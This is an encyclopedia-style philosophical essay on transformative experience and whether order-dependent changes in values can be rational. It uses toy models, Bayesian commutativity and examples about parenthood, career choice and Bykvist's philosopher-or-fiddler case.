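# Transformative experience and whether order-dependent value change can be rational

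## What it means for values to depend on the order of experiences

In philosophy, a transformative experience is one that teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way and also changes what they care about. The usual examples are becoming a parent, going to war, emigrating and converting to a religion. Because such an experience changes the person who has the next one, order can matter. Two people who start out alike may end up with different values if they live through the same experiences and hear the same arguments in different orders. Philosophers disagree about whether such change can be rational, and about whether moral reflection should reach the same result in any order or whether that is too much to require.

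A value is anything a person cares about for its own sake, to whatever degree. Someone who wants money only to pay for their mother's care values her welfare, not the money. A standard is whatever a person currently uses to judge whether an experience or argument should change their values. For example, a person might trust first-hand contact with suffering over any theory about it, or discount whatever they felt while upset. Standards can change along with values, and this causes most of the difficulty, because the person must then judge the change by either the old standard or the new one. Value change is order-dependent when the same experiences or arguments, met in a different order, would leave a person with different values.

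### Transformative experiences and idealized values

The current vocabulary comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), a summary of her 2014 book, distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which they could not learn without having the experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the taste of durian as an example, since hearing that the fruit smells of dead rats does not tell anyone what it is like to eat or whether they will enjoy it. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or values. Tasting durian presumably does this to very few people. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. On her account, the new knowledge often brings about the new values. People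 who know what an experience is like can imagine situations that involve it, and what they discover by doing so can change what they care about. They also bring that ability to every later experience and argument.

The change need not be sudden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses love as its example of slow change. A smile, a coffee and a dinner don't transform anyone, but a person looking back over decades with someone may find that their preferences and projects have become quite different. The change also need not be an improvement. Pereira points out in *Transformative Experiences* that some people come back from war kinder, some more callous, and some much as they were.

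The order of experiences poses a problem for theories that appeal to idealized values, the values a person would hold after some improving process, such as gaining full information and reflecting at length. This process, called the idealization procedure, consists of the information, experiences and arguments a person encounters and the order in which they come. The notion of idealized values is appealing because it allows people to be wrong about what they value. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Some philosophers go further and hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after idealization. Extrapolated volition, meaning what a person or humanity would want if they knew more and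 had thought longer, is a similar idea, and some have proposed it as a goal for powerful AI.

This works most smoothly if the procedure has only one result, which Carlsmith doubts. A person who took in all the same information, novels and experiences in a different order might arrive at "a very different evaluative endpoint".

### Three questions inside "is it rational?"

Asking whether a change of values was rational may mean asking whether it was rational to choose the experience that led to it. On the standard account of rational choice, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, weights each estimate by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. A transformative experience makes these estimates unreliable, because the person does not know what the outcome will be like and may not keep the values they use to judge it. In *What You Can't Expect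 When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues on similar grounds that it is not rational to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Bereavement and serious illness also transform people, but people do not choose them, so the question of whether the choice was rational does not arise.

A different question is whether the change was reasonable, meaning that the experience or argument gave the person a good reason to value things differently and didn't only push them. People often mark this difference by calling one case persuasion and the other brainwashing. Matters of fact can often be checked. If a fiery speaker convinces a crowd that two plus two is five, the crowd is wrong. Carlsmith worries that values can't be checked this way, at least if there is no independent truth about value, and that insight is then much harder to tell from manipulation.

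The question may also be whether the resulting values are coherent, meaning that they fit together well enough to act on. Carlsmith's example of incoherence is a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and who will pay for each swap of tickets until the money runs out. Coherence is worth having, but it does little to show that a change in values was rational, since a brainwasher could turn somebody into a perfectly consistent maximizer of paperclips. The brainwasher could also make the victim look back on the brainwashing as the moment they discovered what really matters, and Carlsmith calls this kind of approval after the fact "too cheap".

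Whether a person chose an experience sensibly, whether it changed their values reasonably, and whether the resulting values are coherent are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A man who signs up for hospice work to win a bet may have made a silly choice, learned something true and important about dying people, and come home with commitments to his family and to the hospice that he cannot reconcile. A woman may join a well-regarded study group after careful thought, fall under the influence of a leader who keeps the members awake until they agree, and leave with a consistent set of values that she had no good reason to adopt. Order-dependence bears mainly on whether a change was reasonable. Even when a person chooses every experience sensibly and ends up with coherent values, we may still suspect that the same experiences in a different order would have led to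 different values.

### Three small models

The following models are illustrations with invented numbers. Suppose that a scale from 0 to 1 gives the strength of someone's compassion, and that this person starts at 0.4. The person will spend a year working in a hospice and will also hear a persuasive argument for egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own interests. In every model, an experience or argument that has already had its effect does nothing more when repeated, but one that had no effect can still have one the next time. Without a rule like this, the person could reach the top of the scale just by returning to the hospice, and it would be unclear whether a difference came from the order of the experiences or from their number.

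In the additive model, hospice work adds 0.3 and the argument subtracts 0.3, regardless of when they come. A person who starts at 0.4 and does the hospice work first rises to 0.7, then returns to 0.4 after encountering the argument. If they encounter the argument first, they fall to 0.1, then return to 0.4 after the hospice work. Their state of mind after the first experience is very different in the two cases, but they end with the same values, so this is not order-dependent value change.

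In the prerequisite model, one input works only after another, and repeating it later removes the difference that the order made. Suppose the number stands for how much someone cares about Persian poetry, starting at 0.2. Course A teaches the language and adds 0.1. Course B covers the poems in the original and adds 0.4, but only for a person who has already taken A. Taking A and then B gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7. Taking B and then A gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3, because the person could not follow B. If they then take B again, they also reach 0.7.

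The lock-in model again concerns compassion, with the same starting point and two inputs as the additive model, but it adds a standard that shifts with the person's values. At 0.6 or more, they regard the argument for egoism as a clever excuse for selfishness and ignore it. At 0.2 or less, they regard the feelings that hospice work stirs up as sentimentality, and the work has no effect on them. If hospice work comes first, it takes the person to 0.7, and they stay there because they ignore the argument. If the argument comes first, it takes them to 0.1, and they stay there because hospice work no longer affects them. Hearing the argument again or going back to the hospice changes neither result. A lock-in effect is order-dependence in which an early input makes a person permanently dismiss a later one.

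Both people the lock-in model produces may be entirely coherent, and each has an explanation of where the other went wrong. The thresholds cause lock-in only when an input is strong enough to close a person's standard. If each input moved the person by 0.1 instead of 0.3, compassion would stay between 0.3 and 0.5, neither threshold would come into play, and both orders would end at 0.4.

### Why ordinary evidence commutes

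Mathematicians call an operation commutative if swapping its inputs leaves the result unchanged, as with 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. For values, commutativity requires that experiencing A and then B lead to the same values as experiencing B and then A. This requirement is attractive largely because it looks like common sense for beliefs about matters of fact. In Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?*, a detective finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and also hears testimony about her alibi. The detective should end up with the same guarded suspicion whichever comes first.

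The usual formal account of learning from evidence, Bayesian updating, has this property, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let p(H) be a person's probability for some hypothesis H. On learning a piece of evidence E, they replace p(H) with their probability for H given E:

p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E)

Call the new set of probabilities q. On then learning F, they do the same again, starting from q:

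q(H | F) = q(H and F) / q(F) = [p(H and E and F) / p(E)] ÷ [p(E and F) / p(E)] = p(H and E and F) / p(E and F)

The term p(E) cancels, and the remaining expression is symmetric in E and F, so learning F first would have given the same result. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, gives an example with bird counts. An observer begins by expecting 25% robins, 33% crows, 25% sparrows and 17% woodpeckers. After one year's count, the expected share of robins rises to about 39%, and after the next year's count it falls to about 34%. If the counts are swapped, the share first falls to about 23% and then rises to the same 34%.

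This result allows the weight of each piece of evidence to depend on the other. For example, someone who has only an enciphered message or only its key learns nothing about the message's content, but someone with both can read it, whichever came first. This closely resembles the prerequisite model, except that the order does not matter. An ideal Bayesian keeps the ciphertext and can go back to it once the key arrives, whereas the student who took course B too early kept almost nothing. The proof does require that E and F stay the same pieces of evidence in both orders, and that the person's initial probabilities already fix how each bears on the other.

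It is harder to say what "the same input in a different order" means for experiences than for propositions. Weisberg, following the philosopher Marc Lange, imagines someone looking at a jellybean in dim light. A first glance raises their confidence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.9. Reversing the numbers, so that confidence goes first to 0.9 and then to 0.8, does not reverse the glances, because a glance that moves someone from 0.1 to 0.9 must be much clearer than one that moves them from 0.8 to 0.9. The same caution applies to the additive model, which assumes that a year in a hospice is worth 0.3 whenever it happens. Weisberg answers that in some cases at least, such as seeing and hearing rain on a window, a person could have had very similar experiences in the opposite order, and the swap should make no difference to what they conclude.

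### The case for asking the same of values

The simplest argument for commutativity is that order is not evidence. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, states the principle for belief: the order in which a person acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe on the basis of it. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give the reason with the example of someone reading two newspaper columns, who has the same total information at the end whichever column they read first. The same argument can be made about values. If the person at 0.7 in the lock-in model is asked why they care so much about others, they can describe what they saw in the hospice. But if they are asked why that should count for more than the argument for egoism, part of the true explanation is that the hospice came first, which explains their compassion without giving anyone a reason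 to share it.

If order matters, then a person's values depend partly on accident. Carlsmith imagines that how someone would work out their values might depend on the weather, on breakfast, or on which books they read in which order. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) found some evidence that position alone affects preference. They offered people at a Boston train station two similar pieces of bubble gum, one placed on a clipboard just before the other. Of those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the piece they had seen first. Among people told to think before choosing, the split was 51% to 49%. The study supports the suspicion that order can influence people's choices for no reason. But it does little to show that order influences people who reflect for years, and it suggests that a little thought can remove the effect.

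The third argument is that where order decides the outcome, whoever sets the order can decide it. In the lock-in model, a teacher can produce a compassionate student by scheduling the hospice before the seminar on egoism, or an egoist by reversing them, without lying or withholding anything. List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, proves a similar result for decisions in which earlier verdicts constrain later ones. Suppose a committee member is inclined to accept that a bridge is unsafe, to accept that an unsafe bridge must close, and to deny that this bridge must close. The bridge closes if the chair puts the first two claims to the vote first, but it stays open if the chair starts with the closure, in which case the member has to give up one of the other claims. List shows that certain failures of rationality in the decision-maker are necessary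 and sufficient for such path-dependence, and that it leaves decisions open to strategic agenda setting. His theorem concerns verdicts on logically connected propositions, and a rise in compassion is not a verdict, so a defender of order-dependent value change can deny that the charge of irrationality applies. The worry about manipulation applies more easily, since it requires only that the outcome vary with the order and that somebody control the order.

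### Learning changes the learner

A ban on all judgments that vary with order would be far too strong, because learning changes the learner. Someone who has sat with the dying understands an argument about other people's suffering better than they did before, and it would be odd to require that this make no difference. Likewise, somebody who judges a second case differently after thinking about a first may have learned something from the first. Sometimes the order is itself informative. Weisberg notes that a driver learns something different from a traffic light that turns from red to green than from one that turns from green to red. An apology followed by another insult also differs from an insult followed by an apology. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that one common form of the ban leads to an untenable conclusion.

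In Weisberg's jellybean example, an earlier lesson changes what a later one means. Someone sees what looks like a red jellybean and also notices that the lamps in the room have a red tint, which undercuts the bean's appearance as evidence of its colour. Suppose the person responds to the bean's appearance by becoming certain that it is red, whatever else they believe. Then the order makes no difference, but even a person who already knows about the lamps becomes certain, which is a mistake. Suppose instead that someone who already knows about the lamps concludes only that the bean looks red. That is more sensible, but now order matters. Someone who sees the bean before noticing the tint ends up certain that it is red, but someone who notices the tint first does not. Weisberg argues that standard Bayesian updating cannot both respect the way background beliefs affect what an experience teaches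 and commute, that is, give the same result in either order.

The formal theory gives less support to commutativity than the short proof suggested, but it does not follow that order ought to matter. Weisberg thinks it should not matter in the jellybean case, and most readers will agree. A sensible person who notices the lamps late uses this new information to discount what they saw earlier, and ends up exactly as confident about the colour as they were at the start.

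The dispute over values is largely about whether people can make this sort of correction when the standard itself has changed. The observer of the jellybean can appeal to a fact about the lamps that either order would reveal. The person at 0.7 may well go back over the argument for egoism, but will do so already thinking it an excuse, and the person at 0.1 reviews the hospice already thinking it sentimental. A defender of commutativity will say that at least one of them has stopped listening. An opponent will reply that the denial of a thing often does look like an excuse to someone who has understood it, and that they are not at fault for seeing it that way.

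### Commutativity and convergence

Convergence is a weaker requirement than commutativity. It requires only that different orders eventually lead to the same values, perhaps after the person has met some inputs again. Carlsmith mentions the hope that, apart from obvious missteps, people might end up in a similar place however they read and reflect. The three models give different results under the two requirements.

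| Model | One order | Reverse order | After repetition | Commutative? | Convergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | hospice first: 0.4 | argument first: 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | yes | yes |
| Prerequisite | A first: 0.7 | B first: 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.7 | no | yes |
| Lock-in | hospice first: 0.7 | argument first: 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.1 | no | no |

Commutativity rules out both the prerequisite effect and the lock-in effect, while convergence rules out only lock-in. The difference matters for the arguments above. If a student takes the poetry courses in the wrong order, whether by accident or because a registrar arranged it, the damage lasts only until the student retakes course B. Under lock-in, the damage is permanent, and so is the influence of anyone who arranged the order.

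Meeting both requirements doesn't show that a person has good values, or even an open mind. A person who ignores every experience and every argument starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.4 in any order, and so meets both. The requirements also don't guarantee that different people will agree, since each compares one person with that same person on another route. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that two ideally rational people can share an endless and growing stream of evidence and still move further apart because of where they began.

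Convergence can also take any amount of time. That may be soon enough for an imagined person with unlimited time to reflect, who can repeat every experience they had too early. Real people often cannot go back. For someone who never gets a second chance, a prerequisite effect leaves the same gap as a lock-in effect, even though repeating the experience would still have worked.

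## Becoming a parent

A person can have a first child only once, so someone who has one at the wrong time cannot try again in a better order. Parenthood is also the main example in the philosophy of transformative experience, partly because so many people choose it after long thought. The replies to Paul's argument against choosing by imagination are about how to choose when the choice will change the chooser, and some also bear on whether the change itself is reasonable.

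### Why the value is hard to know beforehand

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul imagines a person who is healthy, has enough money, and is free to have a child or not. As guides for prospective parents recommend, this person pictures life with a child of their own and life without one, then compares the two. To choose rationally in this way, they need at least a rough value for each life, which Paul argues they cannot have.

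Paul compares people without children to Mary, a character in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived since birth in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Until then, Paul adds, Mary cannot tell whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Similarly, people without children have not held a newborn of their own or lived through the exhaustion and attachment that follow, so they do not know what these are like, or which emotions, beliefs and desires they will bring. Looking after a niece teaches someone how to change a nappy, but Paul thinks it is too different from having a child to teach them what being a parent is like. People without children therefore have no evidence for any value they assign to life as a parent. They may happen to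 guess right, but that would not make the guess rational. The same is true of people who decide against having children because of how they imagine parenthood.

A more cautious rule of choice does not help. Under the maximin rule, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use this rule to order the steak, because they have eaten good and bad steak and fish before. But a visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite cannot use it to decide what to have on toast, because they do not know how bad Vegemite could be for them. Prospective parents also cannot safely rely on what they do know, such as the cost. Paul argues that what it is like to have the child might be so good or so bad that nothing else matters much, a possibility she calls swamping.

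Paul's conclusion covers only choices that people base on what they expect parenthood to be like. It does not apply to a farmer who wants children to help with the harvest. Paul accepts that when people long for a child because they expect to love being a parent, and then find that they cannot have one, their grief is not rational, although she denies that this makes it wrong or blameworthy. Anyone who doubts that such grief is irrational has a reason to re-examine the premises.

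### Whose preferences should count

Parenthood also changes what people want. Paul notes that someone's present preferences might give life as a parent a negative value, while the preferences they acquire by having the child give it a positive one. She says there is sociological evidence that this happens. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes spending more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt, while watching friends become parents. Some of them came to value time with their child more than time with their old friends, though they liked those friends no less than before. His values at the time counted against giving up his evenings, but he knew that the values he would acquire as a parent might not.

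Better forecasting would not solve this problem. Paul concedes that ordinary decision theory would apply if a person had a perfect physical duplicate who had already had a child and could report how to value it. But the duplicate would be reporting with a parent's values. The person would learn exactly how much they would come to value the new life, and would still have to decide whether to go by values they did not yet hold. Paul illustrates the difficulty with a person offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted warmly recommends it, but the person has to wonder whether the bite has distorted the vampires' desires.

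### Choosing in order to find out

In a passage from her 2014 book, reprinted by The Marginalian (2017), Paul proposes that we "choose based on whether we want to discover who we'll become". A couple would then ask whether they want to find out what parenthood is like and how it would change them, however it turns out. They might decide that they would rather not know. Paul holds that such discoveries can be worth having even when they involve suffering that nobody would choose if an easier path were open. She thinks the couple can assess this value now because they can want the discovery without knowing what they will discover.

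Villiger (2024), in a survey article also called *Transformative Experience*, reports that few philosophers have accepted the proposal. One objection applies Paul's own reasoning to it. If the unknown feel of parenthood might outweigh the cost, it might also outweigh the value of discovery, and a parent who is miserable for eighteen years may care little about having discovered what parenthood is like. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If its value lies in how the discovery feels, the couple cannot know it beforehand either. If it is more like the general good of having a wide range of experiences, Paul needs to explain why this good can settle the question when a partner's wishes or the family's finances cannot.

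The most important objection for the question of order is that the proposal doesn't help someone choose between two transformative experiences. Someone deciding between parenthood and years of aid work abroad will discover who they become either way. The same is true of someone who wants both a child and a demanding career and has to decide which to start first.

### What other people's experience can teach

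Most replies concern the claim that nobody can estimate the value of an experience they have not had. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject it by separating what an experience is like from how good it is. Few people know what torture is like, but everyone can tell it would be terrible. In another example, a funfair has a free attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives each visitor a very rare experience. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary, who is deciding whether to go in, has no idea what happens inside, but these reports give her excellent reason to try it. People can also learn by watching others, just as they can tell that a dog racing along a beach with its tail wagging is having a good time. And they can reason from similar experiences. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves caring for children and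 does not much mind the unpleasant parts has some basis for estimating how parenthood would suit him.

You can calculate the expected value of having a child even when parents' reports are mixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of parents who resemble you rate their lives at 8 out of 10, the other 30% rate theirs at 2, and you expect a life without children to be worth 5. The expected value of having a child is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is more than 5.

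The surveys available to Paul did not favour parenthood. In one analysis, no group of parents reported higher overall emotional well-being than people without children, whether grouped by income, marital status, gender, race, education or mental health. But even if the surveys had favoured parenthood, Paul thinks it would be bizarre for Anne, who has always expected a child to make her miserable, to have one because of the statistics. Dougherty and colleagues disagree. In their view, Anne has changed her mind because she has learned something about what would satisfy her. The preferences she is trying to satisfy are still her own, even though the evidence comes from other people.

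According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers that a person who relies on testimony is not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires them to assign its value themselves. That may be true, but Anne's choice can be rational even if it is not authentic. A better reply is that testimony can be poor evidence of what a particular person will experience. The encyclopedia describes an argument of this kind by the philosopher Sarah Moss, which concerns subgroups. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline pain relief do, a woman who might decline it does not know that her own chance is one half. Prospective parents often cannot tell which subgroup they belong to.

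Dougherty and colleagues agree that the evidence about parenthood is messy. They compare it to watching a stranger pull a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then having to say how likely it is that more toothpaste comes next. But this difficulty doesn't come from never having had the experience. They also point out that accepting a first date brings some small chance of becoming a parent, so if Paul's argument shows that nobody can assign a value to parenthood, nobody can rationally decide whether to go on a date. This seems a good reason to think that people can assign such values, if only roughly.

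Villiger lists Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson among the philosophers who argue that we can often decide rationally without knowing how an experience will feel, because its other values are enough. Bykvist and Stefánsson make an exception for the person they call a "texture fetishist", who cares a great deal about exactly how an experience feels. Villiger sides with Paul, arguing that the unknown value of how the experience feels could always outweigh the rest.

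Testimony helps much less with changing preferences. In the calculation above, the ratings of 8 and 2 came from people whose values parenthood had already changed, and the 5 came from you as you are now. Adding them up assumes that both sets of ratings use the same scale and that the parents' new values are the right ones to go by. Standard decision theory evaluates choices by a person's current preferences and has no rule for preferences they will have later. Dougherty and colleagues accept that this is a real problem, but they regard it as an old one that would arise even if everyone knew exactly what parenthood was like.

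### How people judge the decision

Paul's argument applies to people who care mainly about what parenthood will be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tried to find out how many people do. They asked 53 paid online participants without children to imagine deciding whether to have a child, and to rate from 0 to 10 six considerations drawn from an earlier group of volunteers' answers. Talking to one's partner averaged 8.66, costs 8.26, fit with one's other goals 7.85, and imagining the experiences and emotions of being a parent 7.68, although the differences among these four were not statistically significant. When the researchers converted each person's ratings into shares of the whole decision, imagining parenthood received 17%, against 20% for talking to one's partner and 19% for costs.

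Reuter and Messerli give the example of a woman deciding whether to have a child, who gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to costs and 25% to what parenthood will be like. Her partner is strongly in favour, and the finances are neutral, so she splits the weight for costs evenly between the two options. Leaving out what parenthood will be like, which she cannot know, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if parenthood turned out to feel dreadful, and the whole remaining 0.25 went to not having a child, that option would total only 0.425. Reuter and Messerli count her choice to have a child as rational because the unknown part cannot change the result. If the unknown part had half the weight or more, it could always change the result.

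The researchers went through all 32 combinations in which each of the other five considerations points entirely for or entirely against having a child, without asking the 53 people which way each one actually pointed. On average, the unknown part made no difference to the choice in about 65% of the combinations, and the figure was below half for only six people. They conclude that most people have a good chance of choosing rationally. But the 65% comes from a model that treats every combination as equally likely. The figure would be lower for people whose considerations point in different directions, and they are probably the ones who agonise over having a child.

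The model also assumes an answer to Paul's worry about swamping. It scores every consideration between 0 and 1, including what parenthood feels like, so a person who gives that feeling 17% of the weight has limited it to 17% of the decision in advance. Paul's point was that someone who has never had a child may not know how much weight it deserves. Reuter and Messerli also asked parents how they had weighed the considerations when they decided. The parents' answers were similar, except that they gave less importance to costs. This is mildly reassuring, but the parents were remembering a decision whose outcome they already knew.

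Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. If this holds for parenthood, Mary is a poor model for prospective parents. They would still have to decide whether to use their current values or the ones they would have as parents, since a person could predict their future happiness perfectly and still object to what they would be happy about.

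### Changing by choosing

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, distinguishes two kinds of transformative choice by what changes the person. In an event-based transformative choice, a later event changes the person. The event may be an experience, but it need not be. Military training can change a cadet regardless of how it feels, and a pill that scrambled someone's brain would change them with no experience at all. In a choice-based transformative choice, making the choice changes the person. One of her examples is a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her comfortable life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, and who may be a different person as soon as she has chosen. Similarly, a couple might become people who put family first on the evening they commit to having a child, months before they experience having one.

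Chang argues that event-based choices raise no special difficulty for theories of rational choice, partly because she doubts that many experiences are as hard to imagine as Paul supposes. She thinks choice-based ones do, because nearly all theories of rational choice assume that choosing something cannot be a reason for choosing it. Without that assumption, a gangster could give himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps just by deciding to. Chang replies that choosing can create reasons when it amounts to committing oneself, and that limits on this power keep the gangster from abusing it.

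If she is right, some order-dependent value changes are easy to defend. A woman who has committed to raising a child has a reason to turn down a job abroad that she did not have before, much as someone who has promised to help a friend on Saturday has a reason to decline a later invitation. Nobody thinks people are irrational because their obligations depend on which promise they made first. But commitment can explain only part of how parents change. Few of them commit beforehand to losing interest in dinner parties, and many are surprised by what they come to care about.

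### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew responds to the problem of changing preferences by letting all of a person's values count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short Open for Debate post summarising his book, he proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of their past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them and later passes that power to the next.

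Pettigrew multiplies the value that each self gives to an outcome by a weight for that self, then adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She likes to direct her own work, which police officers can rarely do. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and she expects that she would too.

| Career | Value by her present values | Value by the values she would have later in that career |
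|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

For simplicity, Pettigrew gives Aneri's past selves no weight here. If w is the weight on her present values and 1 − w is the weight on her future values, the police career is worth 3w + 10(1 − w), and conservation is worth 5 whatever w is. The two are equal when w is 5/7, or about 0.71. If w is 0.8, the police career is worth 4.4 and she should choose conservation. If w is 0.5, it is worth 6.5 and she should join the police. Similarly, a person who does not now want a child might rationally have one because of the weight they give to the values they would have as a parent.

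Which choice is better then depends on the weights, which Pettigrew specifies only roughly in the post. Future selves must get some weight, because the decision affects them, and so must past selves who made sacrifices for the present one. Beyond this he allows a good deal of freedom. But a person can change their mind about how much weight to give their present values. Suppose that Aneri gives them 0.8 and chooses conservation. In another life she joins the police, and years there convince her that young people cling too tightly to the values they happen to have, and that 0.5 would have been about right. By that standard, joining was the better choice. Each Aneri uses weights that Pettigrew's account may permit, and by those weights each chose correctly. His general formula lets the weights vary with how a person's life goes, although he keeps them fixed in this example. Averaging the two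 sets of weights would not settle which choice was right, since the two Aneris could disagree about how to average them.

Comparing values across selves is difficult too. Pettigrew likens careless comparison to averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones. One simple remedy scores each self's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. He rejects it because a man could raise the score of a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse and worse disasters. Parenthood makes the problem worse because many new parents acquire a new worst outcome, the death of their child, and a burst pipe would then score higher than it did before the birth. Pettigrew offers a different method of matching the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its success as an open question.

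The encyclopedia also describes Paul's objection that Pettigrew has people treat their future selves like strangers with a vote. His approach is also limited because it requires people to describe each outcome in enough detail to include everything any of their selves will ever care about. Otherwise, the recommendation can change with the description. Someone who has never had a child may not know what to include.

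### A child before a career, or after

Ines, a hypothetical woman, wants both a child and a career as a surgeon. In one version of her life, she has a daughter at 26 and begins surgical training at 34. In another, she trains first and has a daughter at 34. Parenthood and work are both familiar influences on what people value. Paul asks whether a new parent will care less about work, and answers that nobody can say beforehand. Aneri's case shows how a job may also shape values.

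When Ines has the child first, she starts her training already used to judging a day by how her daughter is doing. She admires the surgeons' skill, but when a colleague stays until midnight for the third time that week, she wonders who is putting his children to bed. She becomes a good surgeon and finds the work worthwhile, but thinks it has to fit around family life. When she trains first, eight years in hospitals teach her to judge people by whether they can be relied on when a patient is in danger. She loves her daughter once she is born, but leaving an operation to a colleague still feels like letting someone down. Both versions of Ines have now had a child and trained as a surgeon. The first turns down a promotion that would take most of her weekends, and the second accepts it.

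The difference may or may not last. By the age of 50 the two might agree, as the daughter grows up and the novelty of the operating theatre wears off. Or the difference might have become a lock-in effect, with the first Ines dismissing ambition as vanity and the second dismissing domestic life as something to delegate. We can't tell from Paul's argument which would happen, and a useful study would have to follow people for decades. It would also face the difficulty Weisberg raised about the jellybean, that reversing the order changes the inputs. Training at 34 with a child at home is a different experience from training at 26 without one, and the two lives also differ in money, health and seniority.

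Whether parenthood is transformative can depend on the order of a person's experiences. In an exchange reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling knows something about what being a parent is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience, so having a child would not be a new one.

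Each Ines's approval of the order she chose is poor evidence that she chose well, as with Carlsmith's victim of brainwashing. Pettigrew's case of Deborah gives a further reason for doubt. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She should surely wait. But if she does not, she will love the child she has and will not wish she had had a different, healthier one. Likewise, Ines would have had a different daughter had she reversed the order, so in either life she will probably be glad of the order that gave her the daughter she has.

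Some differences between the two lives are harmless. Villiger quotes the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's view that major choices should build on "our past efforts and experiences" and fit our commitments. On that view, a woman who has trained for eight years has a reason to take the promotion that one who has spent eight years parenting may lack. Pettigrew's idea that we owe a debt to our past selves has the same effect, since the second Ines owes something to the trainee who gave up her twenties. If the two lives differed only in this way, each Ines could agree that the other chose rightly, given her history. The difference becomes a problem when they disagree about the same person. If the first thinks any surgeon with a baby should cut back, and the second thinks a surgeon who cuts back is letting her patients down, their values conflict, and a history of commitments does not show which of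 them is right.

### Choosing well and changing well

Even if Paul is right about choosing to become a parent, her argument does not show that parents are irrational to change their values. Suppose one woman becomes pregnant by accident and never compares imagined futures. Another has the perfect duplicate Paul describes and knows exactly how she would come to value being a parent. Paul's argument applies to neither woman, yet both may come to care about their children in the same way as a woman who chose by imagining what parenthood would be like. If the change is unreasonable, it must be unreasonable for all three, and for some reason other than how they chose. Paul does not claim otherwise. She says people can be happy with their choice either way, and objects only when they tell themselves they knew beforehand how it would turn out.

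Judging the change means looking at how it came about and what it commits the parent to. Some of it is plainly learning. A father who has watched a toddler run towards a road may come to care more about how fast people drive past the school, and he can explain why to someone without children. Some of it may be partly biological, as Paul suggests when she mentions the hormonal changes that both mothers and fathers undergo. A biological influence does not make a mother's attachment to her baby a mistake. It gives other people no reason to share the attachment, but she does not usually expect them to. She can put her own child first without believing that the child matters more than anyone else's. A parent who concludes that lives without children are empty is judging other people's lives, and she would need more than the strength of her own feelings to support that conclusion. Some of the surveys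 Paul cites count against it, because people who had never had children reported about as much satisfaction with life as people whose children had grown up and left home.

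## A philosopher or a fiddler: when each life teaches you to prefer it

Like each version of Ines, people often come to prefer the life they have, so their approval is poor evidence that they chose well. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. The philosopher would come to prefer whichever life they chose. In Oxford, they would also find that playing intricate Swedish dance tunes was not for them.

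In another of his examples, a person will come to prefer whichever life they didn't choose. If they marry, they will pick up perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that their own falls short, and wish they were single. If they stay single, they will have less exacting standards and wish they were married.

### Two ways to judge a life

Bykvist writes these cases as small tables. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have while leading one life, and each column gives the life those attitudes are about. A positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are neutral. These are his numbers for the career choice, if we take Oxford as the first life:

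| While living in | Attitude to Oxford | Attitude to Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Sweden | 6 | 8 |

And these are his numbers for the reverse case, if we take marriage as the first life:

| While | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| married | −2 | 0 |
| single | 8 | 6 |

For simplicity, he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a life and concern that life as a whole. He also assumes that these attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic.

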